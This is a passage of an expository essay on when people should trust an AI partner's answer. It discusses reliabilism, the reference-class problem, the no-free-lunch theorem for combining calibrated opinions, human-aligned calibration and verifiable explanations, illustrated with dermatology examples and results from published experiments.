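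She could apply the theory to the classifier alone. Ferrario and colleagues accept that a clinician who uses a reliable AI system is justified in accepting its output. But her own examination may also count as a reliable process, and it supports the opposite answer. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman counts a belief as justified only if the person had no other reliable process available that would have led them not to hold it. Under this condition, she may well have no justified belief in either answer, which avoids the contradiction but doesn't help her decide.

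In another example from Ferrario and colleagues, Jack, a mathematics student, does his exercises with a free chatbot that often makes plausible mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations, tries special cases and compares its answers with his textbook, and he usually finds the errors. Lloyd, who has forgotten his homework, has some reason to accept the result because Jack has done this successfully in the past. But Jack cannot know from his past success whether the next line of the chatbot's proof is correct, so he has to check it.

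Ferrario and colleagues intend their definition for third parties, so they aren't at fault if it doesn't settle Jack's question. They do claim that past complementarity helps at decision time, which is true when Lloyd decides whether to accept the homework or a patient decides whether to accept a diagnosis.

### Which past cases count?

The patient also has a difficulty of her own, because she can count past cases in several ways. Imagine that the team was right in 920 of 1,000 cases but in only 30 of the 50 that most resembled hers:

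| Past cases | Right | Share right | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 920 of 1,000 | 92% | about 90% to 94% |
| The 50 most like hers | 30 of 50 | 60% | about 46% to 74% |
| The 5 most like hers | 2 of 5 | 40% | about 5% to 85% |
| Her own case | Not known | 0% or 100% | None without the label |

As the class of past cases is narrowed to those more like hers, it becomes more relevant, but the estimate becomes less certain. The class of 1,000 gives a precise figure, but most of its cases are unlike hers, and the class of five very similar cases is too small to provide more than a little information.

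Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and it is unclear which frequency should count as the probability for that case. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency. He suggests treating probabilities as conditional from the start. The team's chance of being right given a dark photograph and its chance given only that it is this team are then different quantities, and neither is "the" probability. But this doesn't settle which of them the patient should act on.

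Reliabilism has the same difficulty with processes, as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998) argue in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. The process that produced the patient's belief can be classed as consulting this team, consulting this team about a dark photograph, or consulting a team on a Tuesday. These types can differ in reliability, so reliabilists cannot say whether her belief is justified until they specify which type matters.

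Other theories of knowledge face a version of this problem. Timothy Williamson holds that a belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that the person does not falsely hold it in any similar case. Baker-Hytch quotes Williamson's admission that his theory must then specify how similar a case has to be to count.

A statistician would use more than one row of the table. She could combine the 50 close cases with the overall record by treating the overall record as a certain number of additional close cases with 92 percent accuracy. If she gives it the weight of 50 cases, her estimate is (30 + 46)/100, or 76 percent. If she gives it the weight of 10, her estimate is (30 + 9.2)/60, or about 65 percent. The right weight depends on how much the team's accuracy differs between kinds of case, which the clinic can estimate from its other records. If accuracy hardly varies, the poor result in the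 50 cases was probably bad luck, and the overall record deserves a large weight.

This helps a patient who wants a probability, but it does not solve the philosophical problem, because someone still has to decide which 50 cases were most like hers.

### Replies from reliabilists

Reliabilists have proposed several rules for choosing the right type of process. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2023) tests them on a person who believes whatever an AI system outputs.

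Juan Comesaña would define the type by the evidence on which the person bases the belief. In Buijsman's example, that evidence is always just that the system produced a certain output, so all its outputs belong to one type. That type is too broad, because a single accuracy figure can misdescribe the groups it covers. Buijsman cites software that guessed people's gender from their faces and was right about 99 percent of the time for white men but only about 65 percent for the group with the worst results.

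Comesaña's rule is attractive for a human–AI team, though, because it distinguishes between beliefs based on different evidence. The patient's only evidence is the team's answer. The dermatologist also knows that the photograph is dark and that she and the classifier disagree. If she bases her belief on all of that, it belongs to a narrower type than the patient's, and its reliability may be quite different from 92 percent.

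James Beebe's rule keeps dividing the cases by factors that affect the chance of a true belief until none remain. Critics have pointed out that some further difference always separates the right answers from the wrong ones, so the classes shrink until each contains only true beliefs or only false ones. A belief would then count as justified exactly when it was true. The rational benchmark of Guo and colleagues has the same problem when every case is unique.

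Buijsman's own proposal keeps the broad type but measures its reliability over a limited range of cases. The first limit is that their inputs must be similar to the actual input. He mentions a measure of distance that adds up the differences between two cases, each divided by how much that feature typically varies:

$$\text{dist}(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{m_k}$$

Here $x_k$ and $x'_k$ are the values of feature $k$ in the two cases, and $m_k$ is its median absolute deviation.

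For example, suppose the new patient is 40 years old and has a lesion 6 millimetres wide, and that the typical variation is 12 years in age and 2 millimetres in width. An earlier patient aged 52 with a 6-millimetre lesion is at a distance of 1. Another, aged 40 with a 9-millimetre lesion, is at 1.5, so the first is the closer match. But suppose the first patient's photograph was brighter than the new one by twice the typical variation, and the second patient's was as dark as the new one. Including brightness changes the distances to 3 and 1.5, which makes the second patient the closer match, but someone has to know that brightness matters before the formula can include it.

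Judging a procedure only on similar inputs prevents some absurd results. In the Swedish screening trial, roughly 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, so a procedure that declared every mammogram clear without looking at it would be right about 99 percent of the time. But it would be wrong much more often on mammograms that show a suspicious mass, so a woman with such a mammogram would not be justified in believing its result.

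The second limit is on the content of the belief. A team can be right in 920 of 1,000 cases and still be much less reliable when it gives one answer than when it gives the other:

| Team's answer | Cases | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 100 | 70 |
| Benign | 900 | 850 |

A patient whose answer is "malignant" should use the 70 percent figure to judge how likely that answer is to be right. Buijsman would also count the 50 cancers that the team missed, because the correct answer in those cases was "malignant", and the team would then be right in 70 of 150 cases, or 47 percent. That may be a fair way to assess how well the team detects cancer, but this patient is not one of the 50, because the team did answer "malignant" in her case.

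Buijsman requires the range to be of reasonable size and not chosen just because the process does well there. Otherwise a person who adds numbers instead of multiplying them could claim to be reliable for 2 × 2. He admits that setting the range is a balancing act, and he gives no rule for how large it should be.

Schmidt and Blatt make two further changes to computational reliabilism. First, they hold that reliability depends on the person as well as the machine, so the same output can lead to beliefs of different reliability. If a robot's display reads "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Second, they argue that the required reliability rises with the stakes. A team that is right in 92 percent of cases may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs but not for deciding whom to treat for cancer.

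Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a robot that maps radiation for the police. Its map covers only radiation from solid objects, so an officer has to know that a contaminated laboratory may be dangerous even where the map shows nothing. Similarly, a dermatologist may know that the classifier does badly in poor light.

With these changes, reliabilism can give the person in the team a reason to treat two cases differently. The reason comes from labelled results for similar cases in which the partners disagreed, and from knowing how to recognise such cases. It doesn't depend on CTP, so a team that has never achieved CTP could still have a useful record of this kind.

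### Can outsiders judge reliability?

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three challenges for the theory as a whole. The first is to explain how whatever is supposed to make a system credible, such as expert approval, passes any warrant on to its results. The second is that judging a machine's reliability requires knowledge of its internal features. The third is that errors are hard to diagnose if people do not understand how an opaque system produces them.

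Ferrario and colleagues reply that their checklist requires many different kinds of evidence, all open to challenge, so the justification doesn't depend on any single mark of approval. They accept that knowing how a system works internally can help show that it is reliable, but regard this knowledge as often optional. They respond to the worry about errors by pointing to monitoring, escalation of difficult cases and control of updates.

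The reply about inner workings is reasonable for some failures. The dermatologist discovered the problem with dark photographs by comparing the classifier's answers with biopsies, without knowing anything about its internals. Rare failures are harder to find this way. A team that is right in 920 of 1,000 cases has made 80 errors, and if these have a dozen separate causes, there will be only six or seven examples of each on average. Someone who knew how the classifier worked might predict a failure that the record is too short to reveal. Schmidt and Blatt partly agree with Alvarado. They want independent certifiers to judge such systems for people who lack the expertise, and they want developers to describe the main components, design choices and expected problems to the certifiers.

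The reply about errors is less convincing for the dermatologist, because monitoring helps her with today's lesion only if someone has found a pattern in the earlier errors and the lesion fits it.

### Two duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires both kinds of knowledge for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires a system's provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay alert to the danger of relying on it automatically, and decide "in any particular situation" to disregard or override its output.

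Neither duty applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27 of that year postponed them. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

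Ferrario and colleagues see the Act's emphasis on monitoring and documentation as close to their own view. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal target, because companies would then work toward a yes-or-no score and might neglect the rest of the process. Their argument supports the kind of evidence Article 72 requires, although the article covers the AI system's performance and not the team's. A provider could report its classifier's accuracy every year without recording what any dermatologist thought before seeing the output.

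A loan officer deciding whether to override a model's rating of one applicant needs more than the annual performance figure. The provider's data would help her if they showed how often the model was wrong about applicants with, say, irregular income, because she can see from the application whether this applicant's income is irregular.

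## Do confidence and agreement show whom to trust?

Many AI systems display a confidence figure with each answer. A classifier might rate one lesion as malignant with 80 percent confidence and the next with 55 percent. Unlike a team score, this figure is specific to the case and available when the decision is made. The dermatologist also has a sense of her own confidence and can see whether she and the classifier agree. She might therefore follow whoever is more confident.

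For that, the figures must be accurate probabilities. The usual standard is calibration, which means, for example, that 80 percent of the lesions the classifier rates as 80 percent likely to be malignant turn out to be malignant. A vendor can check this with ordinary labelled cases, without knowing anything about the people who will use the classifier.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules for turning the probabilities from two perfectly calibrated partners into a yes-or-no answer. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate partner. They proved that only rules that essentially always follow the same partner meet even this low standard.

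In symbols, let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the partners' probabilities and let $C$ be a rule that turns them into an answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no. Then

$$\text{if } acc_C(S) \ge \min_i acc_i(S) \text{ in every situation } S, \text{ then } C(p_1, \dots, p_n) = [p_k] \text{ for one fixed } k$$

Here $[p_k]$ is partner $k$'s answer, which is 1 if $p_k$ is above one half and 0 if it is below. If $p_k$ is exactly one half, the rule can give either answer but must always give the same one. The result holds for all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident partner all fail the test, as does any more sophisticated formula.

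Two imaginary clinics show how this can happen. Each has 100 lesions, and in each the dermatologist and the classifier only ever give two probabilities of malignancy, 80 percent and 40 percent:

| Dermatologist | Classifier | Lesions | Malignant in clinic A | Malignant in clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

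Both partners are calibrated in both clinics. In clinic A, the dermatologist gives 80 percent to 50 lesions, of which 40 are malignant, and 40 percent to the other 50, of which 20 are malignant. The classifier's figures are the same. In clinic B, the malignant counts for each partner are again 30 + 10 = 40 of 50 and 10 + 10 = 20 of 50. Each partner alone gets 40 + 30 = 70 lesions right in either clinic.

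When they disagree, one says 80 percent and the other 40. The more confident partner is the one who says 80, because that is 30 points away from an even chance and 40 is only 10 points away. Averaging gives 60 percent, which also means "malignant". If a rule keeps the answers on which both partners agree, it can treat the two kinds of disagreement in only four ways:

| Rule for disagreements | Right in clinic A | Right in clinic B |
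|---|---|---|
| Follow the dermatologist | 70 | 70 |
| Follow the classifier | 70 | 70 |
| Follow the more confident partner, or average | 60 | 80 |
| Always answer "benign" | 80 | 60 |

The rules that combine the two opinions get 10 more lesions right in one clinic and 10 fewer in the other. Only the rules that always follow one partner get at least 70 right in both clinics.

The staff cannot tell from the confidence figures which clinic they work in, because in both clinics the partners give the same probabilities equally often and agree equally often. To find out, someone has to take the cases where the partners disagreed and compare what each said with the biopsy results. The rule that scores 80 in clinic A is very simple, but staff can find it only with this kind of labelled joint data.

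In Clinic A, a lesion is less likely to be malignant if one partner rates it at 80 percent than if neither does. This could happen outside a contrived example if some harmless moles have an odd feature that leads either the dermatologist or the classifier, but never both, to rate them high, while some cancers get low ratings from both.

### Why calibration is not enough

The classifier's 80 percent is an average over all the lesions to which it gives that figure, only some of which also worry the dermatologist. In clinic A, the lesions that worry her are always malignant and the others never are, so once she takes her own opinion into account, 80 percent is wrong for both groups. This is the reference-class problem again, and it can affect even a well-calibrated confidence figure.

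To prove the theorem, Peng and colleagues construct a situation in which a given rule fails. For the rule of following the more confident partner, the construction works like this:

- There are 3 benign lesions that neither partner can identify with certainty.
- The dermatologist cannot tell these 3 from 12 malignant ones, so she gives all 15 a probability of 12/15, or 80 percent. The classifier is certain, correctly, that the 12 are malignant.
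- The classifier cannot tell the 3 benign lesions from 2 other malignant ones, so it gives all 5 a probability of 2/5, or 40 percent. The dermatologist is certain, correctly, that these 2 are malignant.

On the 3 benign lesions, the dermatologist is more confident, so the rule adopts her answer, "malignant", and makes the same 3 errors she makes alone. The classifier makes 2, because it calls all 5 of its doubtful lesions benign. With another 17 lesions on which the partners' roles are exchanged, the rule makes 6 errors on the 34, while each partner alone makes 5.

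The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that combining opinions usually goes wrong, and a particular clinic may well resemble clinic B. It also applies only to fixed rules for yes-or-no questions, scored by the number of correct answers. If the clinic wants a probability and scores it by squared error, averaging can never do worse than the worse partner. In clinic A, averaging reduces the average squared error from 0.200 for each partner to 0.192, but it also reduces the number of correct diagnoses from 70 to 60.

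Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra knowledge that make collaboration work elsewhere. One is knowing that the opinions are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror if the jurors judge independently and each is more often right than wrong. Each partner gives 80 percent to two-thirds of the 60 malignant lesions and a quarter of the 40 benign ones, and 40 percent to the rest. If the partners' figures were independent within each group, we would expect the dermatologist to say 80 and the classifier 40 for 60 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 13.3 malignant lesions and 40 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5 benign ones. The chance of malignancy in such a disagreement would be 64 percent, and the clinic could work this out from the partners' separate records. But nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI system judge independently.

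The other kind of knowledge comes from labeled past cases, which show when each partner tends to be right given the other's response.

### When one partner is certain

The theorem has an exception for a partner who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent. If that partner is calibrated, all such answers are correct, whatever the other partner thinks. A team can therefore follow one partner by default and let the other overrule obvious mistakes. The published version (Peng et al., 2025) gives the example of sports officials, who sometimes leave tennis line calls and soccer offside calls to an algorithm when it is certain.

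A classifier's high confidence does not show that it is right when an expert disagrees with it. Suppose a calibrated classifier assigns a 95 percent probability of malignancy to each of 100 lesions, 5 of which are benign. A dermatologist might disagree with it on exactly those 5, and the classifier would then be wrong every time she disagreed, despite its 95 percent confidence.

Perfect certainty is also hard to establish. If a classifier has made no mistakes in 300 cases that it rated as 100 percent certain, its true error rate in such cases could still be about 1 percent. The exception is more useful when the dermatologist has decisive evidence, such as an earlier biopsy of the same lesion.

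### Adjusting the AI's confidence to the person's

A person who sees two confidence figures will presumably be more willing to act when either is higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that any rational person would do this, and call such behaviour monotone. They prove that in infinitely many situations every monotone way of deciding falls short of the best one, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence rises with the true frequency of the outcome.

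Clinic A becomes one of these situations if missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The best policy is then to biopsy the 40 lesions that both partners rate at 80 percent and the 40 that both rate at 40 percent, because half of those rated at 40 percent are malignant. The 20 lesions they disagree on are all benign. This policy causes 20 unnecessary biopsies and misses no cancers. But hardly anyone would biopsy a lesion when both figures are 40 percent and leave it alone when one of them rises to 80. Someone who biopsies when both figures are 40 percent will biopsy every lesion, which doubles the unnecessary biopsies to 40.

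Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose an additional requirement for the AI's confidence, which they call human-alignment. Let $h$ be the person's confidence that the answer is positive and $b$ the AI's. The AI is perfectly aligned with the person if

$$P(\text{positive} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{positive} \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

The maximum alignment error is the size of the largest violation. In clinic A it is 50 percentage points, because the share of malignant lesions falls from 50 percent to 0 when one partner's figure rises from 40 to 80. If alignment is perfect, at least one optimal policy is monotone. Small violations can cause only small losses.

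One way to achieve alignment is to recalibrate the AI's figure separately for each level of the person's confidence. In clinic A, this would change the display as follows:

| Dermatologist says | Classifier's original figure | New figure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 80% | 40% | 0% |
| 40% | 80% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% |

The new figure is how often lesions proved malignant when the dermatologist and the classifier had given these particular answers, so it reflects her confidence as well as the classifier's. She could simply act on it. However, she would have to state her own confidence before seeing it, and the clinic would need enough labelled joint data to fill in every row.

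To see how common misalignment is, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, including guessing incomes from census data and recognising cities in photographs. The maximum alignment error in the census task was about 30 points. The cities task had only one alignment violation and was the only task in which people with AI advice did better than the AI alone. This fits the theory, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

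Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later controlled the alignment in an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). They recruited 703 people for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. The participant then saw the AI's perfectly calibrated probability that the card was red and could revise the guess.

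The researchers changed the alignment by influencing which 21 cards people saw. In the least aligned group, when a pile had more red cards than the AI's figure suggested, the cards people saw made it look as if it had fewer, and vice versa. So participants who felt surer of red than the AI's figure warranted often had reason to be less sure.

The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group and 0.06 in a group that saw an unbiased selection of cards. Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess. But these groups also saw different cards, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw cards from the same biased selection as the least aligned group, and only the AI's figures were different. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez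 had recalibrated those figures using data from 302 other players. This reduced the maximum alignment error to 0.12 and improved people's final guesses by about 2 percentage points. They expect more calibration data to produce a larger gain, but they have not shown this.

### Early experiments with displayed confidence

Before this theory existed, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested a simpler display in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict incomes from census data, the task that Ma and colleagues later used. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 cases, making a first prediction for each and then choosing between it and the AI's. Half of the participants saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about people similar to the one in question. The cases were spread evenly over five levels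 of AI confidence, from 50–60 percent to 90–100 percent.

The display changed people's behaviour as intended. Participants who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when it was above 80 percent, while those who did not see it switched about equally often at every level. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the AI's answer. But showing confidence had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final predictions. (With only 72 participants, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.)

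The most likely reason is that the same cases were difficult for both the AI and the participants. The AI was right 75 percent of the time and the participants, working alone, 65 percent. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of the AI's confidence, although the gap was smaller at the lower levels. Within each level, the AI must therefore have been right in most of the disagreements, by the same arithmetic as in the clinic with scores of 80 and 70. Someone who knew only the AI's confidence could not have done better than to follow the AI every time. The AI was indeed less accurate when its confidence was low, but low confidence led people to rely on their own judgment, which was even less accurate.

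Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative attribute, from the AI and telling the participants so. This made little difference, perhaps because it lowered the AI's accuracy on ordinary test data only from 84 to 83 percent.

People and AI systems often find some of the same cases difficult, though not all. In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, the human and the AI were both wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases, whereas about 7 percent would be expected if their errors were independent. Pooling easy and hard tasks could account for part of the difference, so we cannot tell from these figures how strongly errors coincide in any one task.

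### Do people know how good they are?

A person might decide whom to trust by comparing the AI's confidence with her own, but the evidence that people's confidence tracks their accuracy is mixed. In a small study, Ma and colleagues found no statistical relationship between participants' confidence and their accuracy. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.48 between the two within individuals, but that figure is based on each person's average accuracy at each confidence rating, which smooths out much of the variation between single cases. Even a person whose "very sure" answers are right more often than her "fairly sure" ones may find it hard to tell whether she or the AI is more likely to be right in a particular disagreement.

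This is why the method of Ma and colleagues does not rely on self-ratings. It uses the decision rules inferred from a person's earlier answers to predict how she would have answered the 10 most similar cases with known labels. The estimate of her chance of being right is

$$CL = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \left[w_i c_i + (1-w_i)\cdot 0.5\right], \qquad w_i = \frac{2}{2+d_i}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the predicted answer to case $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $d_i$ is the distance between that case and the new one. Distant cases thus pull the estimate toward an even chance. If all 10 cases are at a distance of 2 and the rules give the right answer in 8 of them, the estimate is (8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25)/10, or 65 percent instead of 80.

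This method makes up for the shortage of labelled joint data by predicting the person's missing answers. In a test with 30 people, the predictions matched their real answers about 81 percent of the time. When exactly one partner was right, comparing their estimated chances of being right identified the correct partner in 76 percent of cases. Trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70 percent did so in 67 percent.

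In their main experiment, the AI was right in 70 percent of cases. The groups reached the following accuracies:

| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer and both chances of being right | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer, but only after their own if they were likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| The AI's explanation, with its answer hidden if they were likelier to be right | 75.4% |

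The AI's confidence alone produced no gain, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The fourth group gave about one more correct answer in 20 than the second, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.027). The other two improvements are less certain (p = 0.078 for each). The method also suits a task with five simple attributes better than one in which people rely on intuition or on what a lesion feels like. Of the 59 people who saw both chances side by side, 19 said they followed the higher one, but 15 ignored the figures and 14 doubted that a system could measure their ability.

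People who misjudge their own ability will also delegate badly. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had people and an AI classify items and let one pass cases to the other. The AI alone did better than the people alone. The two together did better than the AI alone when the AI passed cases to people, but not when people passed cases to the AI.

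Fügener and colleagues conclude that the reason was a lack of metaknowledge, meaning that people could not correctly judge their own abilities. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, the working paper that preceded the article, reports that distrust of algorithms was not to blame, since participants tried hard to follow a delegation strategy the researchers gave them.

A team can do worse than its AI alone if the person can't tell which cases to delegate. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and is equally accurate on the 50 that are easy for a person and the 50 that are hard for her. She is right on 45 of the easy cases and 25 of the hard ones. If she keeps the easy cases and delegates the rest, the team gets 45 + 40 = 85 right. If she can't tell which cases are easy for her and delegates 50 at random, the team gets about 35 + 40 = 75 right, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

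This does not mean that an AI should always be the one to delegate. Handing its low-confidence cases to people helps only if people do better than the AI on those cases, and in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people did not.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People who never learn whether an AI was right have to judge it by something else. In three randomized experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that participants with no information about the AI's performance relied on it according to how often it agreed with them, especially in cases where they felt confident. This effect changed once participants learned how accurate the AI was overall, and it also depended on how confident they were in the cases where they and the AI disagreed.

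Judging an AI by how often it agrees with you can be reasonable, because an accurate AI will agree with a fairly accurate person more often than an inaccurate AI will. For the same reason, agreement rates among three or more independent sources can be used to estimate their average accuracy. But with only one person and one AI, the person has to assume her own accuracy, and overconfidence distorts her estimate of the AI's.

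In the earlier clinic with accuracies of 70 and 80 percent and independent errors, the dermatologist and the classifier agree on 62 percent of lesions. If she believes that she is right 95 percent of the time, the same agreement rate implies that the classifier's accuracy $x$ satisfies

$$0.95x + 0.05(1-x) = 0.62$$

This gives about 63 percent. She would conclude that the classifier is much worse than she is, when it is better. A classifier that shared her mistakes would agree with her more often and so seem more accurate, although it would be less useful to her.

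Agreement about the present case is a different kind of evidence, and it matters mainly when deciding whether to ask a colleague. In clinic B, a shared answer is right 75 percent of the time, whether it is "malignant" or "benign". In clinic A, a shared "malignant" is always right, but a shared "benign" is right only half the time, so agreement on "benign" is almost worthless there. The staff again need biopsy results to know how often each shared answer is right.

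### Confidence in language models

The early experiments used classifiers that gave a probability with every answer. People who use a chatbot usually see only text and have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared such judgments with the confidence extracted from the model.

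For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen letter. For short trivia questions, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. Then 301 participants read answers with explanations, without seeing these probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is useful here too. In this case, it is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher confidence rating, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the ratings distinguish correct from incorrect answers no better than chance. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have an AUC of 0.5, for example if it is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent confidence for every answer.

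| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were right, but the normal explanations conveyed little of it. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

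Such phrases influenced people. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's ratings were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They simulated this with data they had already collected and did not run a new experiment with a model that adjusted its wording.

Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and better-matched wording did not make those answers more accurate. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects. Participants adopted the model's answer in 82 percent of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no better answer, though in practice she could look it up or ask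 an expert.

These models are several generations old, and the selected questions included many on which the models were unsure. Newer models would answer more of them correctly and might express doubt differently, so the exact values probably no longer apply. The problem remains for any system whose users see its text but not its probabilities.

People's self-confidence also interferes with their use of AI advice. In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. Seeing its answers improved their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8 percent. After they read the explanations, it was 48.8 percent. The paper reports a mismatch between participants' confidence and the quality of their decisions.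 Its test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so these figures are rough.

The more confident participants were at the start, the less likely they were to adopt an AI answer that contradicted theirs. Each additional point of confidence reduced the odds by about 42 percent. At that rate, someone who would follow the AI in half of such disagreements would follow it in 37 percent if she were one point more confident, and in 25 percent if two points more. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as in the past, most participants would have done much better to follow it every time, however confident they were.

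## When can the decision-maker check the AI's answer instead?

A decision-maker can sometimes check an AI's answer instead of deciding how far to trust it. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, she can check by multiplying the two numbers. Ferrario and colleagues argue that an AI would be redundant if the correct answer were known at decision time. Factoring is an exception because she can confirm the answer in a few seconds once the program has proposed it, but would have needed much longer to find the factors by hand.

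### The maze

Fok and Weld believe that an AI's explanations are useful when they let a person check its answer. In their main example, a person must decide whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. The AI answers yes or no and explains a "yes" by highlighting a path. She can check that path by following it and looking for walls, which takes time in proportion to its length. Without the highlighted path, she could only trust the answer blindly, ignore it or solve the maze herself, which may mean searching every branch.

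Some well-known problems in computer science have the same structure. One is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. A computer may need a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network to answer this, but it can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

A person can check a "yes" answer by following the path the AI highlights, but she has no such shortcut for a "no." Suppose the AI judges 100 mazes, half of which have a path, and makes 20 mistakes. In 10 of them it answers "yes" although no path exists, so the path it highlights must cross a wall, and she can catch all 10. In the other 10 it answers "no" although a path exists. It highlights nothing, so these mazes look just like the 40 where "no" is correct. She can search all 50 mazes herself or accept that a fifth of the "no" answers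 are wrong.

A line that crosses a wall shows only that this path is invalid. The maze may have another one, so she still has to solve it.

Fok and Weld cite a similar finding about groups of people. In a 1986 study by Laughlin and Ellis, a group trying to solve a mathematical problem needed only one member who had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others.

### Explanations that do not allow a check

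Most explanations in experiments on AI advice show which features of a case influenced the AI's answer, but they rarely let anyone verify it. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that consist of highlighted text. One is a passage from a trusted source stating that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, which is enough to confirm the answer "Ulm". The other highlights the praise in a film review that the AI classified as positive. The reviewer praised the special effects but called the film terrible, so the AI's answer is wrong even though the review does contain the highlighted praise.

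The features an AI highlights to explain its answer can occasionally expose a blunder, for example if it diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But an AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons, so the explanation looks fine. It can also be right for a bad reason, so a person who rejects its answer may reject a correct one. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the case from scratch and saves no time.

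For a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. A valid path through the maze is just as convincing if the AI guessed "yes" and drew the path afterwards.

### The review of experiments

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 decision tasks from 25 papers. For each task, they record whether the explanations allowed a check and whether the team achieved CTP:

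| Did the explanation allow a check? | Tasks | Team beat both partners |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

The five successes in the first row are a maze task and four question-answering tasks. The second row includes predicting income, reoffending and loan default, spotting fake reviews, and classifying images. In the second row's three successes, the teams also beat both partners when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence, so it is unclear whether the explanations contributed anything. One of the three is Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school questions.

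The pattern is weaker evidence than it appears, because it does not come from a systematic review. Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed a check, presumably knowing how the experiments had turned out. The kind of explanation also varies with the kind of task. The tasks in the first row all have answers that someone can demonstrate, while many in the second concern uncertain events or other people's opinions. In some of these tasks, the AI was so much better than the participants that a team could hardly have beaten it with any explanation.

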